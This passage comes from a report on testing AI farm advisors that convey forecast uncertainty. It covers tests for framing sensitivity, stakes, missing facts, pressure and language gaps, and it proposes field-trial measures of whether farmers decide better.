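| Original template | 36.8% |
| Conversational wording | 34.2% |
| Conversational wording, with an instruction to ignore how the odds are phrased | 22.8% |
| Both probabilities stated in a standard form | 6.7% |

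The standard form gave the chance of the good outcome and the chance of not getting it in one sentence. It worked much better than the instruction, reducing the changes to about the 7.1% that occurred when a model answered identical wording more than once. An advisor's software can convert every forecast into this form before the language model drafts a recommendation, for example "25% chance of a long dry spell, 75% chance of none".

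The study is limited because it used single questions instead of conversations, none of the questions were about farming, and most had no correct answer. A model can also give the same wrong advice every time. A 7.1% disagreement between repeats is too high for farmers, because about one in 14 pairs of identical questions would get different advice.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, got more encouraging results when they asked 20 models to choose between gambles with stated payoffs. Gain or loss wording barely affected models trained to reason step by step, but it strongly affected ordinary conversational models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models barely affected, yet it changed its advice in 32.6% of cases in FrameBench-HPS. One possible reason is that the gambles stated what each outcome was worth, while the FrameBench-HPS scenarios often didn't. Without the costs,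 a model has no threshold to compare with the probability. The test should therefore include farm questions in versions with and without costs.

Ge and colleagues also replaced the probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. This changed conversational models' choices a great deal and reasoning models' choices less. An advisor may receive a base rate as a list of past seasons, so the test should include that format.

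### Changing the stakes

The rewording test checks that advice stays the same when nothing important has changed, but advice should change when the farmer's costs do. In the harvest example, the chance of heavy rain is 35% and drying costs $40 a hectare. If rain would do $80 of damage, the threshold for harvesting is 50%, and the farmer should leave the crop to dry in the field. If it would do $160 or $400, the threshold is 25% or 10%, and the farmer should harvest. The advisor should give 35% as the chance of rain in all three cases.

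Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, ran a similar test, RiskEval, on ten models. A right answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses between 0.1 and 100 points. Under the rule given earlier, a model facing a penalty of L points should answer only if its chance of being right is above L / (1 + L), which is 9% for a penalty of 0.1, 91% for a penalty of 10, and 99% for a penalty of 100.

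As the penalty rose, the models kept answering almost every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions that they mostly got wrong. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

The models' stated confidence also stayed about the same, which is correct, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. The researchers could therefore apply the rule themselves by withholding every answer whose stated confidence was too low. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's average score from −0.52 to −0.17 and GPT-5-nano's from −0.69 to almost zero. These scores are points per question divided by 1 plus the penalty, so that large penalties don't dominate the average.

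Declining every question would have scored zero, higher than any of the ten models scored even with the rule. The models were too overconfident for the rule to work well. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence, for example, averaged 91%, with a calibration error of 84 points. Applying a threshold in code is still sensible for a farm advisor, but it can't make up for a badly calibrated probability.

If the advisor's code compares the probability with the threshold, the stakes test mainly shows whether the language model gets the farmer's costs right. Its test cases should include prices per sack and per acre, a cost the farmer corrects later in the conversation, and insurance that covers part of the loss.

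### Handling missing facts

In the earlier irrigation example, the advisor couldn't make a sound recommendation until it knew whether the farm was irrigated. Test cases for this should come in pairs. In one version, the farmer doesn't mention irrigation, and the advisor should ask about it. In the other, the farmer has already mentioned a well, so asking would waste time.

*MIRAGE* (Dongre, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind, built from real conversations between the public and experts at Ask Extension, an American advice service. At each point, the model had to decide whether to answer or ask for more information. The best model, GPT-4o, was right 63% of the time, or 65.5% when told to reason first. A simple statistical classifier trained on the conversations did better, at about 70%. A fixed rule was right 98% of the time when given a list of what was known and what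 was missing, so the hard part was noticing what the user had left out.

The scores don't show how a current advisor would do with farmers, because newer models may do better and many of the questions came from gardeners. It is also worth checking how much any advisor uses the place and date of a question, since supplying them raised GPT-4.1's accuracy at identifying plants, pests and diseases by only 1.6 points. A farm advisor that uses location so little could give the same sowing advice in two different climates.

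The pass criterion limits both needless questions and missed ones. Without the limit on needless questions, an advisor could pass by asking every farmer about everything, and many farmers would give up before they got an answer.

### Resistance to pressure

FrameBench-HPS and RiskEval used single questions, so neither shows how a model responds when a farmer argues. A pressure test needs conversations in which the farmer objects several times, with arguments that didn't appear in training. For example, the farmer might say "You were wrong last year", which shouldn't lead the model to change its estimate of a 25% chance.

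As in training, some objections should contain real evidence. "The agriculture officer told me 10%" is a hard case because the officer may have a newer forecast. The advisor should ask when the officer's forecast came out and what event it covered, and keep its own number until it has a reason to change it.

The test should score the probability and the recommendation separately, because an advisor can keep its probability the same and still give in to pressure by changing its recommendation to "you could sow if you feel confident."

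### The same tests in every language

*AgriEval* (2025) tested 51 language models on farming questions in Chinese. A test in one language can't show whether a model gives equally good advice in another. To check that, a developer needs to test the model on the same cases in every language the advisor offers, using translations by people who know how local farmers talk.

Using the same cases makes small gaps easier to detect. Suppose an advisor handles 285 of 300 cases correctly in English and 270 in Hindi. If 9 cases fail in both languages, 6 fail only in English and 21 only in Hindi. The gap is 15 cases, or 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.7 points:

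√(6 + 21 − 15² / 300) / 300 ≈ 1.7%

A gap three times its standard error is unlikely to be chance, so the advisor isn't ready for release in Hindi.

Voice services should be tested on recordings of farmers with regional accents, with engines and wind in the background. Testers should also ask farmers which number they heard, because a listener on a poor line could confuse similar-sounding numbers, such as *pachchees* (25) and *pachaas* (50) in Hindi.

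### What to leave to expert judges

Programs can check most of the suite, but a person still has to judge whether a reply expresses the right doubts sensibly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications*, propose that experts score "uncertainty expression" from 1 to 5. A reply scores well if it "states boundaries when evidence is insufficient or in-person confirmation is needed". The paper doesn't explain how a 2 differs from a 4, and nobody has yet reported results from using the scale.

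Dongre and colleagues score management advice for accuracy, relevance, completeness and conciseness, so a reply could lose marks for the length that a useful probability adds. The scale proposed by Li and colleagues improves on this by including uncertainty, but an expert using it might give full marks to "Weather is unpredictable, so consult your local officer", which gives the farmer no useful information. An expert also can't tell from one reply whether a probability of 25% is calibrated.

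People also disagree about how certain a text sounds. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, three raters scored 280 replies for expressed certainty on a five-point scale. Their agreement was 0.42 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff advised relying on ratings only when alpha is above about 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.67 and 0.8.

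Testers often use language models as judges because experts are expensive. For its AI-AgriBench leaderboard, the Center for Digital Agriculture (2026) at the University of Illinois has three models compare each answer with one of 416 reference answers that experts edited. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) also used a model to judge plant-health advice in *AgriGym*, but say the evidence that it agrees with experts is preliminary. Their judge scored the quality of each answer and of the evidence gathered for it, but not how well the answer expressed uncertainty.

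A checklist of yes-or-no questions would leave less room for disagreement than a five-point scale:

- Does the reply name the event, place and dates?
- Does it give the forecast tool's number?
- Does each expression of doubt concern something specific that could change the decision?
- Does it tell the farmer how to settle that doubt, or when a better forecast will come?

A program can answer the second question and much of the first. At least two agronomists who know the district should answer the other questions independently, without knowing which version of the advisor wrote the reply. If they often disagree on a question, the developer should rewrite it before using their answers to decide whether to release the advisor.

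## Measuring whether farmers decide better

An advisor can pass every test before release and still make no difference, because farmers may ignore it, misread it or already know what it tells them. Only research with farmers can show whether they make better decisions with it. Most of that research so far has been about forecasts delivered by people rather than by AI advisors.

### The Telangana trial

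*Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of monsoon onset forecasts in 250 villages in Telangana, in southern India, during the 2022 season. The researchers excluded heavily irrigated villages and divided the rest at random. Farmers in 100 villages could get the forecast, farmers in 50 could get insurance against a late monsoon, and farmers in the other 100 got neither. The three groups had 497, 248 and 495 households, according to *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials.

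The Potsdam Institute in Germany issued the forecast about 40 days before the rains. Interviewers first told farmers that the forecast had been within a week of the true start in 37 of the past 50 years, including each of the last 10. They then said that the monsoon was "likely to start over Telangana between June 11th and June 19th", that a dry spell would probably follow from 20 to 29 June, and that continuous rain should come after that.

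This wording specifies the event, the place and the dates, and a farmer can work out a probability of about 74% from the record. But the wording gives no separate probability for the dry spell, which matters a lot for sowing. Ten almost rainless days would make the first rains a false onset under the definition in India's 2025 forecasts.

To measure beliefs, the interviewers gave each farmer ten beans to spread over a row of two-week periods. Farmers first laid the beans out to show when the monsoon had arrived in the past ten years, then moved them to show when they expected it this year. The interviewers repeated the exercise a few weeks after the forecast. Farmers in the comparison villages were off by about ten days on average, and the forecast reduced this by about two and a half days. Farmers moved only part of the way towards the forecast, which is reasonable when it misses one year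 in four.

All the farmers who received a forecast got the same one, for an average monsoon. An earlier monsoon means a longer growing season, so the forecast was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain and good news for those who had expected late rain. The table compares each third of the farmers with similar farmers who got no forecast. The well-being figures, in standard deviations, come from an earlier version of the paper, *The value of forecasts* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025).

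| What the forecast meant to the farmer | Land planted | Spending on seed, labour and other inputs | Farm profit | Farm profit without flood losses | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain later than expected | −22% | −9% | −$401 | −$341 | +0.14 |
| Rain about when expected | −3% | −4% | −$119 | −$96 | 0.00 |
| Rain earlier than expected | +21% | +31% | −$65 | +$498 | +0.05 |

Farmers who received good news were also 17 percentage points more likely to grow a cash crop such as cotton. Across all farmers, the effects on farming nearly cancelled out, so measuring only the average would have made the forecast appear to do almost nothing.

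The profit figures are much less certain than the changes in land. In early July, after farmers had planted, floods hit many of the villages, and more than half of the farmers reported losses from them. Those with good news had spent more and planted more valuable crops, so they had more to lose. The fifth column leaves out everyone with flood losses, and in it profits move in the same direction as planting, as one would expect. But Burlig and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and none of its three profit figures is statistically significant.

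Spending on food rose by 7%, or 87 cents per person over 30 days, and an overall index of well-being rose by 0.06 standard deviations. The evidence for both is weak, and the food result is no longer statistically significant once Burlig and colleagues correct for testing several outcomes.

The trial is good evidence that smallholders change large decisions in a sensible direction when someone they trust gives them a forecast with a record of its accuracy. It can't show what happens after a wrong forecast, because this one was right.

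### Other evidence from farms

Indian farmers also seem to distinguish useful seasonal forecasts from useless ones. Rosenzweig and Udry (2013), in *Forecasting Profitability*, compared the India Meteorological Department's forecasts of monsoon rainfall with farmers' spending at planting time. In areas where the forecasts had skill, a forecast half a standard deviation wetter raised this spending by two-thirds. Farmers in other areas didn't respond to the forecasts.

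Farmers who used skilful forecasts had higher profits on average, but their profits also varied more from year to year. A farmer who spends more after a promising forecast loses more when it fails. An evaluation that reports only the average gain would miss this extra risk, which matters most to households with little in reserve.

Forecasts can also affect people who never hear them. Rosenzweig and Udry (2019), in *Assessing the Benefits of Long-Run Weather Forecasting for the Rural Poor*, found that migration and rural wages respond to forecasts in areas where the forecasts have skill. If an advisor persuades half the farmers in a district to plant less, labourers may find less work, and a survey of the advisor's users would miss them.

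Patt, Suarez and Gwata found that a workshop in Zimbabwe made farmers more likely to use the seasonal forecast. Farmers who said they had changed their farming because of the forecast also reported better harvests, relative to their own past ones. But farmers chose whether to use the forecast, so the more careful ones may have been more likely both to use it and to harvest well.

Trials of AI advisors with real harvests are rare. In one, researchers entered ChatGPT (GPT-4o) in a farm management competition where experienced growers manage similar plots. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (2026) reports that the AI's plot ranked in the top third for yield and did better than the average farmer's. The AI used irrigation water less efficiently than average, and it wasn't among the best for profit, partly because of simple decisions about selling the grain,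 which the AI didn't make.

The study shows that a now-old model could run a crop competently when it had good data. It shows much less about advice under uncertainty. The model sometimes lacked current weather forecasts and irrigation costs, both of which it would need to compare a probability with a threshold. The researchers also adjusted some of its recommendations. Because the AI took the farmer's place, the result can't show whether a farmer who consults an AI decides better than one who doesn't.

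### Why one season's profit can't settle the question

Aitken and colleagues state in their Proposition 3 that a single-season trial generally can't estimate a forecast's average value, even if it measures every farmer's income perfectly. Their example is a forecast that gives an 80% chance of a regional flood, which leads farmers to take precautions. The flood happens either to everyone or to no one, so if it doesn't happen, the trial measures only what the precautions cost.

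Suppose the precautions cost each farmer $30 and prevent a $150 loss if there is a flood. At an 80% chance of a flood, they are worth $90 on average (0.80 × 150 − 30). In the one year in five without a flood, a trial would show that the forecast cost each farmer $30. Enrolling 100,000 farmers would reduce the margin of error but would not correct this mistaken estimate of the forecast's value.

The error can be very large. Rosenzweig and Udry (2019), in *External Validity in a Stochastic World*, used several years of data from farms in India and Ghana to work out how the return on money spent at planting depends on rainfall, then combined this with long rainfall records. In both countries, an estimate from any one year had only a 5% chance of falling within 30 percentage points of the average return.

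Studying more seasons helps with this problem but not with the one in Proposition 4, that a good forecast can lower a cautious farmer's average income. The household with $200 is right to hold off at a 25% risk of a false onset, but holding off lowers its average income, so the good advice would look like a loss even in a century of perfect income records.

In Telangana, farmers whose forecast was bad news had lower farm profits than similar farmers who got no forecast, but they were the only group whose well-being clearly improved. This may be because they were cautious, or because some of them put money into other businesses instead, although the evidence for the second explanation is weak.

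### Counting changed decisions

Aitken and colleagues propose measuring whether farmers change their decisions. A farmer who understands a calibrated forecast and then changes plans must expect to do better with the new plan, because the old one was still available. The evaluator doesn't need to know which decision was right, or to wait for the harvest.

By Proposition 5, the number of farmers who benefit from a forecasting service is at least the average number who change a decision because of a single forecast. It can be much larger. Suppose 1,000 farmers sow only if the chance of a false onset is below 30%. The base rate is 25%, so without a forecast they all sow. The forecast probability is 40% in two years out of five and 15% in the other three. The forecast changes their decisions only in the 40% years, which averages 400 changed decisions a year. But all 1,000 farmers benefit, because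 having the forecast every year raises their expected income from $10 to $18 a season.

A trial of this service would find no changed decisions in three seasons out of five, so finding no change in one season doesn't prove that a forecast is useless.

According to Proposition 6, a trial that measures decisions perfectly is at least as likely to detect a benefit as one that measures income. The forecast can affect income only through decisions, and prices, pests and floods then add noise. In the Telangana results, the standard error for farmers with good news was 11% of the average for land planted but 35% of the average for farm profit. Measuring profit as precisely as land planted would have taken about ten times as many farmers.

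These results depend on the forecast being calibrated and on farmers understanding it. A farmer who misreads the odds and delays sowing has also changed their decision, possibly for the worse.

Counting how many farmers change their plans can favour the worse of two messages. Suppose 1,000 farmers plan to sow when the risk of a false onset is 25%. Of these, 300 have $200 each and should hold off, which is worth $20 to each. The other 700 have $2,000 each and should sow, because holding off would cost each the equivalent of $8.

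| Message | Poorer farmers who hold off | Better-off farmers who hold off | Changed decisions | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear odds, which everyone understands | 300 | 0 | 300 | $6,000 |
| An alarming warning | 250 | 350 | 600 | $2,200 |

The warning changes twice as many decisions but does about a third as much good. An AI advisor makes this problem worse because its fluent recommendations can persuade farmers who haven't understood the odds.

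A changed decision also doesn't show that a farmer learned anything. In Telangana, farmers who could get insurance invested 0.13 standard deviations more, although their beliefs about the monsoon stayed the same. This was reasonable, because the insurance would pay out if the rains came late. But an evaluator who counted only decisions couldn't have distinguished the effect of insurance from the effect of information.

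### A measurement plan

Changes in farmers' decisions are therefore useful evidence only alongside measures of what farmers understood and what they stood to lose. To find out whether conveying uncertainty helps, a developer should randomly assign villages to three groups: one with only the usual sources of advice, one with an AI advisor that names the most likely outcome, and one with the same advisor with odds and a recommendation. Comparing the last two groups shows what the odds add. The developer should assign whole villages because neighbours can forward messages, even though Burlig and colleagues found no sign that their forecast had spread within villages.

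| Measure | Main cost | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | A short call to about 300 farmers | Whether farmers understood the odds, within days |
| Beliefs before and after | Two interviews per farmer, in all three groups | Whether the advisor changed what farmers expected |
| Choices compared with thresholds | An interview about costs and a check on sowing dates | Whether choices suited the odds, after one season |
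| Income over many seasons | A harvest interview every year, in several regions | Whether advice pays when the odds are clearly on one side |
| Harm among the poorest | A larger sample of poor households and a visit in the lean months | Whether the advisor leaves more of them in serious trouble |
| Use after a miss | Almost nothing, but several years of waiting | Whether farmers come back |

Interviews are the largest expense. If each costs $15, interviewing 1,240 households (the size of the Telangana trial) three times a season would cost about $56,000. India's 2025 forecasts cost less than three cents per farmer, so a developer can't interview every user. The cheaper measures should come first, since harvest interviews are of little use if half the farmers misread the message.

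**Comprehension.** A day or two after farmers receive the advice, an interviewer asks them what might happen, where, by when, and in how many seasons out of 100. The advice should reach them in the usual way, by voice or text, because people understand a message better when an interviewer reads it out slowly. If 80% of 300 farmers answer correctly, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. This measure can rule out a message, but it can't show that the message helps farmers decide.

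Farmers who don't use percentages can show their beliefs by dividing beans among time periods, according to how likely they think the monsoon is to arrive in each. Twenty beans, each standing for 5%, let farmers distinguish 25% from 30%, which ten beans can't do. The time periods should also be shorter than the range of dates in the forecast. Burlig and colleagues had planned to divide farmers into those with good news and those with bad news, but had to change the plan because about 40% of the farmers expected the monsoon within the forecast dates.

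The evaluator should compare farmers' beliefs with the forecast rather than with the weather that followed. In Telangana the two comparisons gave the same result because the forecast came true. In a year when a good forecast turns out wrong, the beliefs of farmers who understood it will be further from the actual weather than the beliefs of those who ignored it, so comparing beliefs with the weather would make understanding the forecast look like a failure.

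Before the season, the interviewer asks each farmer the same questions about costs and savings that an advisor would, and calculates the farmer's threshold. Later, the evaluator checks whether the farmer sowed or waited, and compares that day's forecast with the threshold to judge whether the choice was sound, regardless of the weather that followed.

Some mistakes cost more than others. For a farmer who cares only about average income, the expected cost of a wrong choice is:

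total at stake × |probability − threshold|

In the sowing example, $200 is at stake and the threshold is 30%. Holding off at a 5% risk costs $50 on average, while holding off at a 25% risk costs $10. The evaluator should add up these costs for each group of villages instead of counting mistakes. For poorer households, the evaluator should use what the gamble is worth to the household, as in the earlier wealth table.

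Comparing a farmer's choice with the forecast and the farmer's own figures is the most informative measure for its price, but it works only if the forecast is calibrated and the figures are roughly right. Past seasons can show whether the forecast is calibrated. Asking for the figures before the forecast arrives prevents farmers from adjusting them to justify what they did. A farmer who goes against the odds may know something the advisor doesn't, such as that the field has a well, so the interviewer should ask for the reason before recording a mistake.

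**Income.** A trial needs more seasons when the average incomes from acting and holding off are closer. If farmers hold off at a 25% risk of a false onset, they lose $60 in most years and save $140 in the others. They lose $10 on average, but results vary so much between years that a trial would need about 300 independent seasons to show that the average effect is below zero. At a 60% risk, holding off gains $60 on average, and about 11 seasons are enough. Running the trial in several regions can provide these seasons sooner, but only if the regions' weather differs.

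An evaluator can get more from a few seasons by measuring the effect separately where a dry spell came and where it didn't. Suppose holding off saved $130 in the first case and cost $55 in the second. At a 25% risk, the average effect is:

0.25 × 130 − 0.75 × 55 ≈ −$9

The weights come from the forecast, so it doesn't matter how many dry spells the trial happened to include. But the two sets of villages may differ in other ways. In Ghana, Rosenzweig and Udry found that comparing wet and dry villages within one year gave different results from following the same farmers over several years. One likely reason is that the wetter villages were also richer. So the evaluator should follow the same villages through both kinds of season.

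**Harm among the poorest.** Average income can rise while a few households lose everything. The evaluator should decide in advance which households count as poorest and ask them about specific events, such as selling a work animal, skipping meals, or being unable to buy seed for the next crop. If one of these events normally happens to 10% of poor households, detecting a rise to 15% would take nearly 700 poor households in each group, and more if neighbours suffer the same losses. The sample has to come from village lists, because the advisor's records leave out people without phones. It should also include landless labourers, whose wages may depend on what others plant.

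Some of these households will suffer losses after sound advice, so a bad season alone doesn't show that the advisor did harm. The evaluator should compare them with poor households in the other two groups and check whether the advice suited their thresholds. The interviews should cover distress as well as money. Burlig and colleagues found signs of somewhat worse mental health among farmers for whom the forecast was bad news, even though their economic well-being improved.

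**Use after a miss.** The advisor's records show who asks again after an event it gave a high probability doesn't happen. Coffee farmers in Karnataka became less likely to answer the next call, so some decline in use is normal. It matters more whether farmers consult the advisor before the next sowing, which takes at least a year to find out. A trial in one district may also run for years before its first miss.

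Use and trust are weak evidence of benefit. In Telangana, farmers' trust in the forecast rose during the season, and those with flood losses ended up trusting it slightly more than the others (7.1 against 6.8 out of 10). They seem to have understood that the forecast covered when the monsoon would begin, not whether there would be floods. But farmers can also trust an advisor that is confidently wrong, and some may stop asking because they have learned to judge the odds themselves. A short call to farmers who have stopped can show whether they gave up on the advisor or no longer need it.
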